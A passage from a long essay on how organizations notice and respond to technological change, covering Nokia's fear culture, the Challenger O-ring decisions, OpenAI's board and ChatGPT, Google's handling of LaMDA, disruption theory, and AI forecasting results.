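At companies whose executives also talked a great deal about large power plants, more talk about the new system was not associated with greater adoption. Eklund and colleagues read what such companies had written and found that executives often described solar power as a threat to the existing business. Edison International, a California utility that said less about large plants, told analysts in 2015 that it saw "more opportunities for growth than we do threats".

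Subsidiaries can leave a company both promoting and obstructing a change that its executives have noticed, as happened at Southern Company. Southern bought a leading supplier of small-scale energy systems in 2016 and presented itself as a leader in the field. One of its subsidiaries, Georgia Power, was building homes with rooftop solar, while another, Alabama Power, charged customers a monthly fee for having it. Critics said the fee wiped out at least half of the savings.

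The published version of the study, Eklund, Raj and Eggers (2025), *Attention Focus and New Opportunities*, gives more weight to competing issues and to the number of different things executives attend to. Both weakened the link between attention and action, especially at smaller companies, which have less attention to divide. A small AI lab with few layers of management may therefore act quickly on one priority but have nobody free to deal with a second.

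Unlike AI companies, the utilities are often local monopolies that can lobby regulators or set prices to discourage solar panels, and adoption depends as much on their customers' choices as on their own. Adoption was also slow. By 2018 only 1.3% of American residential customers had solar panels, so a utility that largely ignored solar may have made no mistake.

*Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of American banks between 2002 and 2010, a period that includes the mortgage crisis. Banks were more likely to break with past practice and cut their exposure to real estate loans if their top managers' attention was both focused and consistent over time. A burst of interest after an alarming report would be focused but not consistent.

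### What word counts can't measure

Counting words lets a researcher treat hundreds of companies alike, and hindsight can't alter the documents because they date from before the outcome. But companies also use letters to shareholders and analysts' calls to promote themselves. *Learning Fundamentals from Text*, a working paper on annual reports, found that companies choose where to put information in them to influence what investors focus on. A chief executive might write about fiber optics because it is fashionable, or leave out a project to hide it from competitors.

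Word counts may also lead readers to confuse cause and effect. If a company has already decided to enter a market, its next letter will probably mention that market, and the attention will seem to have caused the entry. Measuring attention a year before the entry reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a large investment can take several years to plan.

More fundamentally, how often someone mentions a topic doesn't measure their judgment about it. LeCun has spoken about language models for years, mostly to explain what is wrong with them, and a simple count would rate him as highly attentive. A letter signed by the chief executive also doesn't show what engineers several levels down knew but did not pass on. Researchers have to talk to people inside the company to learn that.

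### Fear at Nokia

At the end of 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, Nokia was selling about half of the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34%, while Apple's had grown from 3% to 16%. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) carried out 76 interviews with Nokia's top and middle managers, its engineers, and outside experts to find out why such a capable company had failed to respond.

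About a year before the iPhone's launch, Nokia's staff knew it was coming and had fairly good specifications for it. A middle manager pointed out in a market review that Nokia had no touch screens in development. The chief executive forwarded the message to his subordinates, writing "Please take action on this". An executive who worked closely with him recalled that the chief executive raised the subject at every executive group meeting. Confidential documents from the time confirm that top managers gave touch screens a high priority.

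The trouble lay between top and middle managers. Top managers dealt with customers, competitors and investors, and feared them. One said his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would run a version of the operating system Apple had spent decades developing for its computers. Middle managers saw much less of the outside world. Their job was to carry out instructions, and when they questioned the company's direction, the usual reply was "Don't challenge me, but focus on implementation."

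Middle managers at Nokia feared their bosses and one another. Several people described the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at subordinates, and one executive pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Nokia reorganized often, and staff sometimes had to reapply for their jobs. Many of them lived in Finland, where few other employers could offer a comparable career. Managers also worried that if they criticized a colleague's project, that colleague would attack theirs at the next chance.

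They therefore made their reports too optimistic. Some faked progress in demonstrations, hid bad results from user tests, or waited for somebody else to mention a problem first. A manager quoted on the website Paul Writer recalled the reasoning: "Why tell top managers about this? It won't make things any better." The top management team included no software engineers, so it was poorly placed to catch the exaggeration. One executive believed a touch-screen phone was almost ready when it was far behind schedule.

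Top managers held information back too. They knew that Symbian, Nokia's main smartphone operating system, was inferior to Apple's and that a replacement would take years. One told Vuori and Huy that he couldn't say so publicly because he feared for Symbian's sales and his own staff had to keep believing in it. After Apple introduced the iPhone, the chief executive said publicly that nothing he had seen required Nokia to change its thinking. (A researcher who counted words in such statements would have concluded that the company was calm.) Many middle managers concluded that there was little to worry about. Nokia then kept putting people and money into the next phones instead of the software that all its phones would need.

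Managers who share a fear can block a warning even when several people send it. Suppose a warning has to pass through four managers, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on intact. The probability that it reaches the top is 0.8^4, or 41%. If five engineers send the same warning through separate chains of four managers, and all the managers decide independently, the chance that at least one warning gets through is 93%. But if all the managers are afraid of the same chairman, they will tend to stay silent together, and the extra routes will help much less. An executive who hears no bad news from five departments may therefore have only one piece of evidence, and it may reflect fear of the chairman rather than the state of the departments.

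### Other explanations for Nokia's decline

Vuori and Huy did their interviews between 2012 and 2014, when everyone already knew the outcome. Fear is also a convenient explanation for everyone involved, because middle managers can say they knew the truth but did not dare to speak, and top managers can say that nobody told them. To limit such bias, Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events and compared their accounts with documents. They also sent their findings to 331 people who had worked at Nokia. Only 37 replied, 34 of whom confirmed the findings. Even before the interviews, a former employee's 2008 book had described an "atmosphere of fear".

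The evidence that fear distorted Nokia's internal reports is therefore fairly strong, but it is harder to show that this distortion caused the company's decline. *Leaders who can read collective emotions are more effective* (Huy, 2016), a short article for managers, goes too far in calling middle managers' collective fear the reason for Nokia's slow reaction.

One reason for doubt is that other established phone makers did badly too. Between 2007 and 2010 Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14% to 2%, and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%. Frightening chairmen are unlikely to explain all of these declines. A simpler explanation is that phones had become small computers, so success depended on software, while the established companies were best at radio technology and hardware. Tushman and Anderson would call this a competence-destroying change.

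Another explanation concerns apps. Customers want a phone with many apps, and developers want to write for phones with many customers, so a lead on either side tends to grow. Nokia was in a difficult position because developers found Symbian hard to work with, and the company ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year, each of which could need its own software changes. Stephen Elop, who became chief executive in 2010, took this view the following February, when he told staff in a memo that competitors were winning with whole ecosystems, not just devices.

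Honest reports might not have changed Nokia's most important decision, which was to keep developing its own operating system instead of adopting Google's free one, Android. Nokia hoped this would protect its profits. Samsung, apparently the only traditional phone maker to prosper, adopted Android. But Nokia's top managers had reason to be wary of Google. In 2007 Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience that included one of them that within a few years phones would be little more than displays and all the value would be in online services. Adopting Android might have helped make that happen.

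Many of Nokia's middle managers were also overconfident. They sincerely thought the iPhone was a bad phone because the first version lacked the fast 3G connection of Nokia's best models, and they compared the phones Nokia was planning with those Apple had already released. This is much closer to Kasper's dismissal of Canon's aligner than to withholding a warning out of fear, though a company could have both problems at once.

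Fear probably delayed Nokia when it had no time to spare, because it led executives to believe that their own software would soon be good enough. If they had known how far behind it was in 2008, they could have made a hard choice about Android two years earlier. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) traces how Nokia eventually moved from phones into network equipment by 2013, and finds that several groups in the organization helped top managers contain their first emotional reactions to the options.

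### How damage came to seem normal on the space shuttle

People can also report a problem faithfully without alarming anyone. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers had dealt with those rings in the years before the launch.

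The space shuttle's design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When engineers found that gas had eroded one during the second flight, in 1981, they studied it and concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. They classed the risk as acceptable. Later flights brought more damage, and each time the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. In July 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the joint, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

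Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal. Each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before, and the engineers generally followed NASA's rules for assessing risk. Vaughan disputed the popular view that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the accident, judged the reasoning more harshly. He argued that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and flights that survived it did not demonstrate a margin of safety.

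The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers struggled to make their case partly because they had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had suffered damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones.

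The commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it or that the O-rings had recently had problems. NASA had a formal process for passing concerns up through several levels of review, but once a lower level had classed a risk as acceptable, the levels above had less reason to look at it again.

Challenger was much closer to an avoidable miss than Nokia was, because the evidence was available. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a July 1985 memo that a joint failure could cost lives, and waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm. The skeptic about language models who started again from 5% after every success made a related mistake.

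### How OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT

OpenAI's board controlled a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. Yet two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, got no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to depositions that GeekWire reviewed, they found out from screenshots on social media.

McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was not surprised, because she had become "used to the board not being very informed", but she thought the episode showed that OpenAI's process for important decisions was inadequate.

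Altman described the release as a "research preview" of existing technology. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the board about this launch. Both sides had reasons to shape their accounts, since Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, but their agreement on the main point makes it more credible.

The OpenAI directors who weren't told about the launch were outsiders, whose job included checking on the insiders. GeekWire's summary, that the board learned about it on Twitter, is a little too broad, because the board also included Altman and his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, who all worked at the company.

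Altman's description was also largely accurate. The model behind ChatGPT was closely related to ones that OpenAI already offered to developers, and few people at the company expected it to reach 100 million users within two months. So staff probably weren't hiding a capability shift they had recognized. The label "research preview" made the launch seem too minor to report to the board, and the people who chose that label would also have had to send the notice. A rule requiring OpenAI to tell the board in advance about anything it opens to the general public would have covered ChatGPT even if nobody predicted its success.

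## Why Google held back the chatbots it had built

Google had a chatbot broadly similar to ChatGPT well before November 2022, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had presented it on stage. He had the evidence and the power to act on it, so Google's delay must have come mostly from how the company weighed what it knew.

### Meena and LaMDA

Around 2018, a year after Google researchers published the transformer, a YouTube engineer named Daniel De Freitas began building a chatbot as a side project. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the result, Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Paid raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since a program that always answers "I don't know" makes sense most of the time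 but tells you nothing. The average of the two percentages was 79% for Meena, 86% for humans, and 56% for Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot of an older kind.

A more important result in the paper concerned *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word and is roughly the number of words it is choosing between. Across eight versions of Meena, conversation scores rose almost linearly as perplexity fell, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.93). Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that lowering perplexity further might bring a human-level score within reach. In the same month, OpenAI published its finding that larger models trained with more computing power predict text better. Anyone who combined the two results had a rough forecast of much better chatbots nearly three years before ChatGPT.

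Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, then joined the project. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and enlarged it to 137 billion parameters. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) explains that the system writes several possible replies, discards any it rates as unsafe, and ranks the rest. In the ranking, making sense counts three times as much as being specific or being interesting. The system then checks its factual claims with a search tool. In one conversation, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is implausible because Gascoigne's first solo shows came after Miró's main career. The search found no support for this, so LaMDA instead told the user that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arranging.

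### What the developers asked for

De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would revolutionize how people search the internet. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, describes what happened to their requests, mostly citing unnamed people who knew about the requests.

| Date | Proposal | What Google decided |
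| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | A limited release of Meena, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2 to researchers | Leaders refused, because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness |
| From 2020 | Putting LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users | The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives did not allow a public demo |
| 2021 | Releasing LaMDA to the public | Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise a release, and they left to found a company called Character |
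| May 2022 | Releasing a version of LaMDA at Google's annual conference | Google decided against it |

The account of the last decision comes from Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired after he said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said the company dropped the plan when his claims began causing controversy internally. Google did put LaMDA into an app called AI Test Kitchen, but 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) noted that the app's three demos were far more limited than ChatGPT.

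Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, wrote on Google's research blog that the company was not releasing a demo because of the challenges of safety and bias. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, said Google also thinks a lot about damage to its reputation. TheWrap also pointed to advertising, because Google earns money when people click on ads beside search results, and ads are awkward to fit into a conversation.

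Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was then working at Google. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he estimates that half the people there were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search. The other half thought it was the future of search. He said this years later, while running Microsoft's AI business, so the even split should not be taken literally.

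His claim that LaMDA was already ChatGPT is also doubtful. Google invited the novelist Robin Sloan to try a writing assistant based on LaMDA, but he soon found it of little use (O'Brien 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Google had trained LaMDA largely for engaging conversation, with raters scoring how interesting its replies were, while ChatGPT's first users asked it for recipes and code reviews. Google's skeptics may have been right about LaMDA but underestimated what a similar model could do with different training.

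### The response to ChatGPT

Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want to let people produce text in bulk without any controls. He did not think it would be responsible "for us to be the people driving that".

At a company-wide meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that chatbots "can make stuff up" and that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, Entrepreneur reported. That month, Pichai reassigned teams to AI in what the press called a "code red". Google also created a fast-track safety review, the "Green Lane", and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products.

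Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT.

Lemoine had predicted in December that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would release LaMDA, "which would smoke ChatGPT". But Bard did not outperform ChatGPT. A Google spokesman later said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product, and Bard's troubles support that. A company that holds back a prototype may therefore overestimate the value of being able to release it later, because it will still have most of the product work to do.

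### How existing customers win the budget

The best-known theory of why capable companies let this happen comes from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen. Christensen calls an innovation *disruptive* if it is at first worse by the standards of an industry's main customers but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. It starts with customers the leading firms don't much want, then improves until the main customers switch too.

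Leading firms often know all about the new technology. In Christensen's account, they fail because of how they allocate resources. Middle managers decide which projects to support long before a proposal reaches the chief executive. Their careers depend on backing projects that sell, so they choose the ones existing customers are asking for. Hsu and Cohen, in *Spotting Disruptive Opportunities through Competitive Experience*, say the theory traces the problem to rules of good management, such as looking after dominant customers and requiring a minimum return on investment.

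Christensen's main evidence came from disk drive makers. In 1985 engineers at Seagate, a leading manufacturer, had working prototypes of a smaller, 3.5-inch drive. The marketing department showed them to Seagate's customers, who made desktop computers and wanted more storage rather than a smaller drive. Seagate shelved the project. Former employees of Seagate and another drive maker then sold 3.5-inch drives through a new company, Conner Peripherals, to makers of portable computers.

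The resemblance to De Freitas and Shazeer is obvious, but Christensen's theory only partly fits Google. LaMDA had support inside the company. Google trained it for 58 days on 1,024 of its specialized AI chips, and Pichai personally tried to keep its developers. Christensen's theory is mostly about projects that fail in middle management, but Google's top executives decided not to release LaMDA.

The theory itself has also done badly under examination. In 2015 the management scholars Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh went through 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples, and asked experts on each industry whether four elements of the theory were present:

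1. The established firms were steadily improving their products.
2. Those improvements went beyond what customers needed.
3. The firms had the ability to respond to the new technology but failed to use it.
4. They floundered as a result.

Only seven of the cases, or 9%, had all four. In many of the others, a company lost out for ordinary reasons, such as high costs inherited from the past or a new technology it could not realistically match.

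This was a demanding test, since a case could fail on one element even if managers had favored their existing customers just as Christensen described. But it shows that "disruption" is a poor default explanation. Google would also fail the test, because it had the ability to respond and, though slow to use it, did not flounder. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) complained in *Disruptive Innovation* that practitioners widely misunderstood the theory's core principles, and it is easy to make that mistake by applying the theory to every incumbent that is late with a product.

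### What an incumbent gains by replacing itself

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a simpler explanation, which does not depend on middle managers or any other detail of how a company works. Suppose an incumbent earns a profit of 100 from its current product and could earn 130 from a new one that replaces it. The incumbent would gain only 30 by switching, while an entrant with no existing product would gain the full 130. If the new product costs 50 to develop, the entrant will develop it and the incumbent won't, even though both understand it perfectly. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

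Arrow's incumbent is secure, so it will go on earning 100 if it does nothing. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that an incumbent facing a possible rival has a second motive, to launch first. Suppose its profit will fall to 40 if a rival launches the new product alone. The incumbent's gain from acting then depends on whether the rival launches.

| Situation | Profit if the incumbent acts | Profit if it does nothing | Gain from acting |
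| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rival is coming | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| A rival will come unless the incumbent acts first | 130 | 40 | 90 |
| A rival will come whatever the incumbent does | 80 | 40 | 40 |

With a development cost of 50, acting is worthwhile only in the middle row. If the incumbent isn't sure which of the first two rows it is in, and puts the probability of the rival launching at r, its expected gain is 30 + 60r, which exceeds 50 when r is more than one third. A company can be right about what a technology does and still make a bad decision because it underestimates the chance that somebody else will launch it.

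Igami (2011) measured the strength of these opposing motives in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, using data from 1981 to 1998 on manufacturers in the disk drive industry, which Christensen had studied. In the version published in 2017, the reluctance to replace existing products explained more than half of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants, even though incumbents had lower costs when they acted and a strong motive to act first. The replacement effect therefore has better statistical support than Christensen's full theory, at least in this industry.

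This explanation also fits the timing of Google's decisions. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022, so Google had an unusually large amount to replace. Its estimate of r should have been rising from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and it reached certainty on the day ChatGPT came out. Google changed course within weeks, although chatbots were about as accurate in December as in November. However, no public document shows a Google executive refusing to release LaMDA to protect search revenue. Suleyman reports that staff raised the worry, and the rest is inference from the company's incentives.

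### What a threat does to an organization

A company that feels threatened can usually find the money to respond. Clark Gilbert, a management scholar, studied how American newspapers responded to the internet and in 2005 distinguished two kinds of inertia. *Resource rigidity* is a failure to change what a company spends money on, and *routine rigidity* is a failure to change how it works. Newspapers that saw the internet as a threat overcame resource rigidity and spent heavily, but the sense of threat made their routine rigidity worse. Managers concentrated authority at the top, experimented less and fell back on what they knew, so many of the new websites were little more than copies of the printed paper. Newspapers found it easier to treat the internet as an opportunity when they ran the online business separately from the print one.

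Google fits the first half of this well. It moved staff, sped up approvals, and in April 2023 merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis, whose doubts about language models had ended with GPT-3. The second half is harder to judge. The review routine that had blocked LaMDA loosened rather than hardened, but Google at first kept the new product separate from its most valuable routine, the search page. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the product's head told staff Bard was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Google may have been protecting its old business, or this may have been the kind of separation that helped some newspapers.

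### When waiting is the better choice

The third row of the table, where a rival will come whatever the incumbent does, suggests that a late response can be the right one. *Disruptive Timing*, by Chu, Li and colleagues, develops this idea in a mathematical model. An entrant chooses when to launch a new technology, and the incumbent then chooses whether and when to switch to it. Each technology improves partly through progress that helps every company equally, such as cheaper chips, and partly through a company's own experience of selling the product. An incumbent that switches gives up the experience it has built with its old technology.

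If a new technology is improving quickly for everyone, and neither the incumbent nor the entrant has to pay much to adopt it, the incumbent's best plan is to let the entrant take some of the market and switch once the technology matures. The two companies then share the market. *Disruptive Timing* calls this "passing disruption" and offers Google as a possible example, arguing that an immediate switch from ordinary search to generative AI would have cost it tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in profit.

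Some historical evidence suggests that waiting can work. The blog Digitopoly (2014) describes a study of 50 years of the speech recognition industry, in which many incumbents waited to see which innovations succeeded and then acquired them. Google did something similar in August 2024, when it paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character's technology and brought De Freitas and Shazeer back.

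Google has survived its delay. TheWrap called it a $1.2 trillion company in December 2022, and Fortune (2026) put its value at $3.9 trillion in February 2026, describing a resurgence driven by its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returning to hands-on work. Its Gemini models are again among the strongest. But this recovery doesn't prove that the delay was a good decision. Chu and colleagues concede that a company that is wisely waiting looks exactly like one that is being destroyed while it is happening.

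The model also explains why a company might not want to rebuild its search engine around a chatbot, but Google faced a different question in 2020 and 2021. De Freitas and Shazeer first asked for outside researchers to have access and later asked for a public demo, neither of which required Google to give up search revenue. And because the model treats each company as a single decision-maker, it can't represent one whose staff disagreed as sharply as Suleyman describes.

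### How much of the delay was restraint

Google had evidence for its worries about safety, much of it from LaMDA's own developers. Thoppilan and colleagues found that making the model bigger improved its conversation but did little for its safety, which needed separate training. Even after that training, LaMDA remained well below human level on safety. They also found that known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world.

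An error rate like that matters more to Google than to a startup. Stanford's president, interviewing Brin in 2025, said Google handles 10 million searches a minute. If a chatbot like LaMDA had answered 1% of those with a factual claim, it would have given about 27,000 unsupported answers a minute. Not all of them would have been false, but people who use Google assume it finds reliable sources.

When Google withheld Meena in 2020, MIT Technology Review thought this was "probably a good thing", because Microsoft's chatbot Tay had begun posting racist abuse within hours of its release in 2016. Later events also gave some support to Google's caution. In February 2023 Microsoft had to limit its new Bing chatbot after it gave users inaccurate and sometimes unhinged replies. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character and Google, alleging that one of Character's chatbots had contributed to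 her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the companies later agreed to settle. The LaMDA paper had warned in 2022 that its safety measure did not capture harms that develop slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot.

Google's staff gave their reasons before anyone knew the outcome, so the reasons were not excuses invented afterward. It is less clear that safety was the deciding one. Google relaxed its standards when a competitor appeared, and told the Wall Street Journal that because there was so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Though this looks bad, a sincerely cautious company might have done the same, because withholding a chatbot prevents much less harm once millions of people are using a rival's. People were also learning from ChatGPT to be skeptical of chatbots, and it was drawing criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google.

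Google's refusal to give outside researchers limited access is more revealing, since a company worried mainly about harm to users has good reason to let them look for problems. A company worried about its reputation has less reason to do so, because the researchers may publish what they find. Yet even a careful release had drawbacks. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, and LeCun told a forum that it was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Meta's Galactica, which had fewer restrictions, lasted three days. Google's executives could reasonably have expected either result for a chatbot of their own.

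### The step that failed

In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) gave a Stanford audience two explanations. The first, a failure to fund the technology, was that Google "underinvested" after publishing the transformer and did not take it seriously enough. The second, a failure to value it, was that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Brin was speaking with hindsight, as a founder who had returned to work on Gemini, but he had little to gain from either admission.

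Google probably did underinvest in language models in the early years. OpenAI's GPT-3 was larger than LaMDA and came out earlier. But in April 2022 Google published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. When it mattered most, Google had the models, the chips and the money. It also had someone with the authority to approve a release, so the last step, acting, was not the obstacle either.

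The remaining explanation is that Google's leaders misjudged how much each risk mattered. They gave great weight to the harm a chatbot could do to users, to the company's reputation and perhaps to its revenue, all of which they could picture clearly, but too little to the chance that a small company with less to lose would release one first. They could have seen that risk without predicting ChatGPT's popularity, because OpenAI was already selling access to its models and De Freitas and Shazeer had left to start a competitor.

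Part of the delay was an avoidable miss. Google had the evidence, two of its own researchers had interpreted it correctly, and the company had the means to respond without releasing anything to the public. It could have built and tested a finished product, opened it to selected outsiders, and decided in advance what to do if a rival released one first. Its refusal to release LaMDA to 500 million Assistant users in 2021, however, was defensible.

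A company that withholds a system because of the consequences of releasing it can reverse that decision when circumstances change, as Google did within weeks. If the company has instead failed to recognize the system's capabilities, it must first learn what the system can do, as Microsoft found during its six months with BERT. People outside the company have trouble telling these two situations apart. Anyone who judged the state of AI in mid-2022 by the publicly available chatbots would have seen BlenderBot and three small demos, and would have badly underestimated what the leading laboratories already had.

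## What forecasts of AI progress missed, and why

Google's leaders underestimated the chance that a rival would release a chatbot first, and Hassabis was slow to believe that bigger language models would be useful. Better forecasts might have prevented both errors. Since 2022, several groups have collected numerical predictions about AI for specific dates, many of which have now passed.

### The 2022 tournament

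From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved the accuracy of others' forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

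By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
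| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Researchers often score a probability forecast with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84, while someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

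One bad score proves little, because events given a 2% chance should happen 2% of the time. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

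Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI because experts tend to expect a lot from their own field. In climate technology, the same optimism made the experts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. An organization that always trusted experts over superforecasters would have done better on AI but worse on hydrogen.

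Neither group's individual forecasters beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula either. The institute cautions that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where it is hard to do better than assuming that things will carry on as before.

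### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people what would happen in AI during 2025. Most had some experience in the field, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the survey's organizers to compare the median forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
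| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI treats Cybench as the only forecast that missed badly. But it later revised the OSWorld result upward, which means that forecast was also too low, by almost 13 points. The Cybench error was still the largest, at 20 points. The best model failed on 18% of the tasks, while the median forecaster expected 38%.

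Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on written explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. That argument counts the difficulty twice, because the models' score of only 35% already reflected it.

Other forecasters expected labs to be reluctant to report high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This was sensible after Google's treatment of LaMDA, but it is a prediction about disclosure rather than ability. A bank defending its network needs to know what models can do, whether or not anyone has published the scores, so it should ask for separate forecasts of ability and disclosure.

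Forecasters did somewhat better on OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, which it did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened. Many had doubted that a model could be much help to someone without expertise.

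They also expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning their current revenue scaled up to a full year, to be $16 billion at the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the old figure gives $14 billion and tripling the new one gives $19 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

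### What a time horizon measures

A score of 82% on Cybench is hard to interpret without knowing the test, and no model can score more than 100%. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure without a ceiling. They work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has a model try the same tasks. A model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this relationship. One way to write the curve is:

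P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. The 80% horizon is shorter, and is a quarter of h if k is 1.

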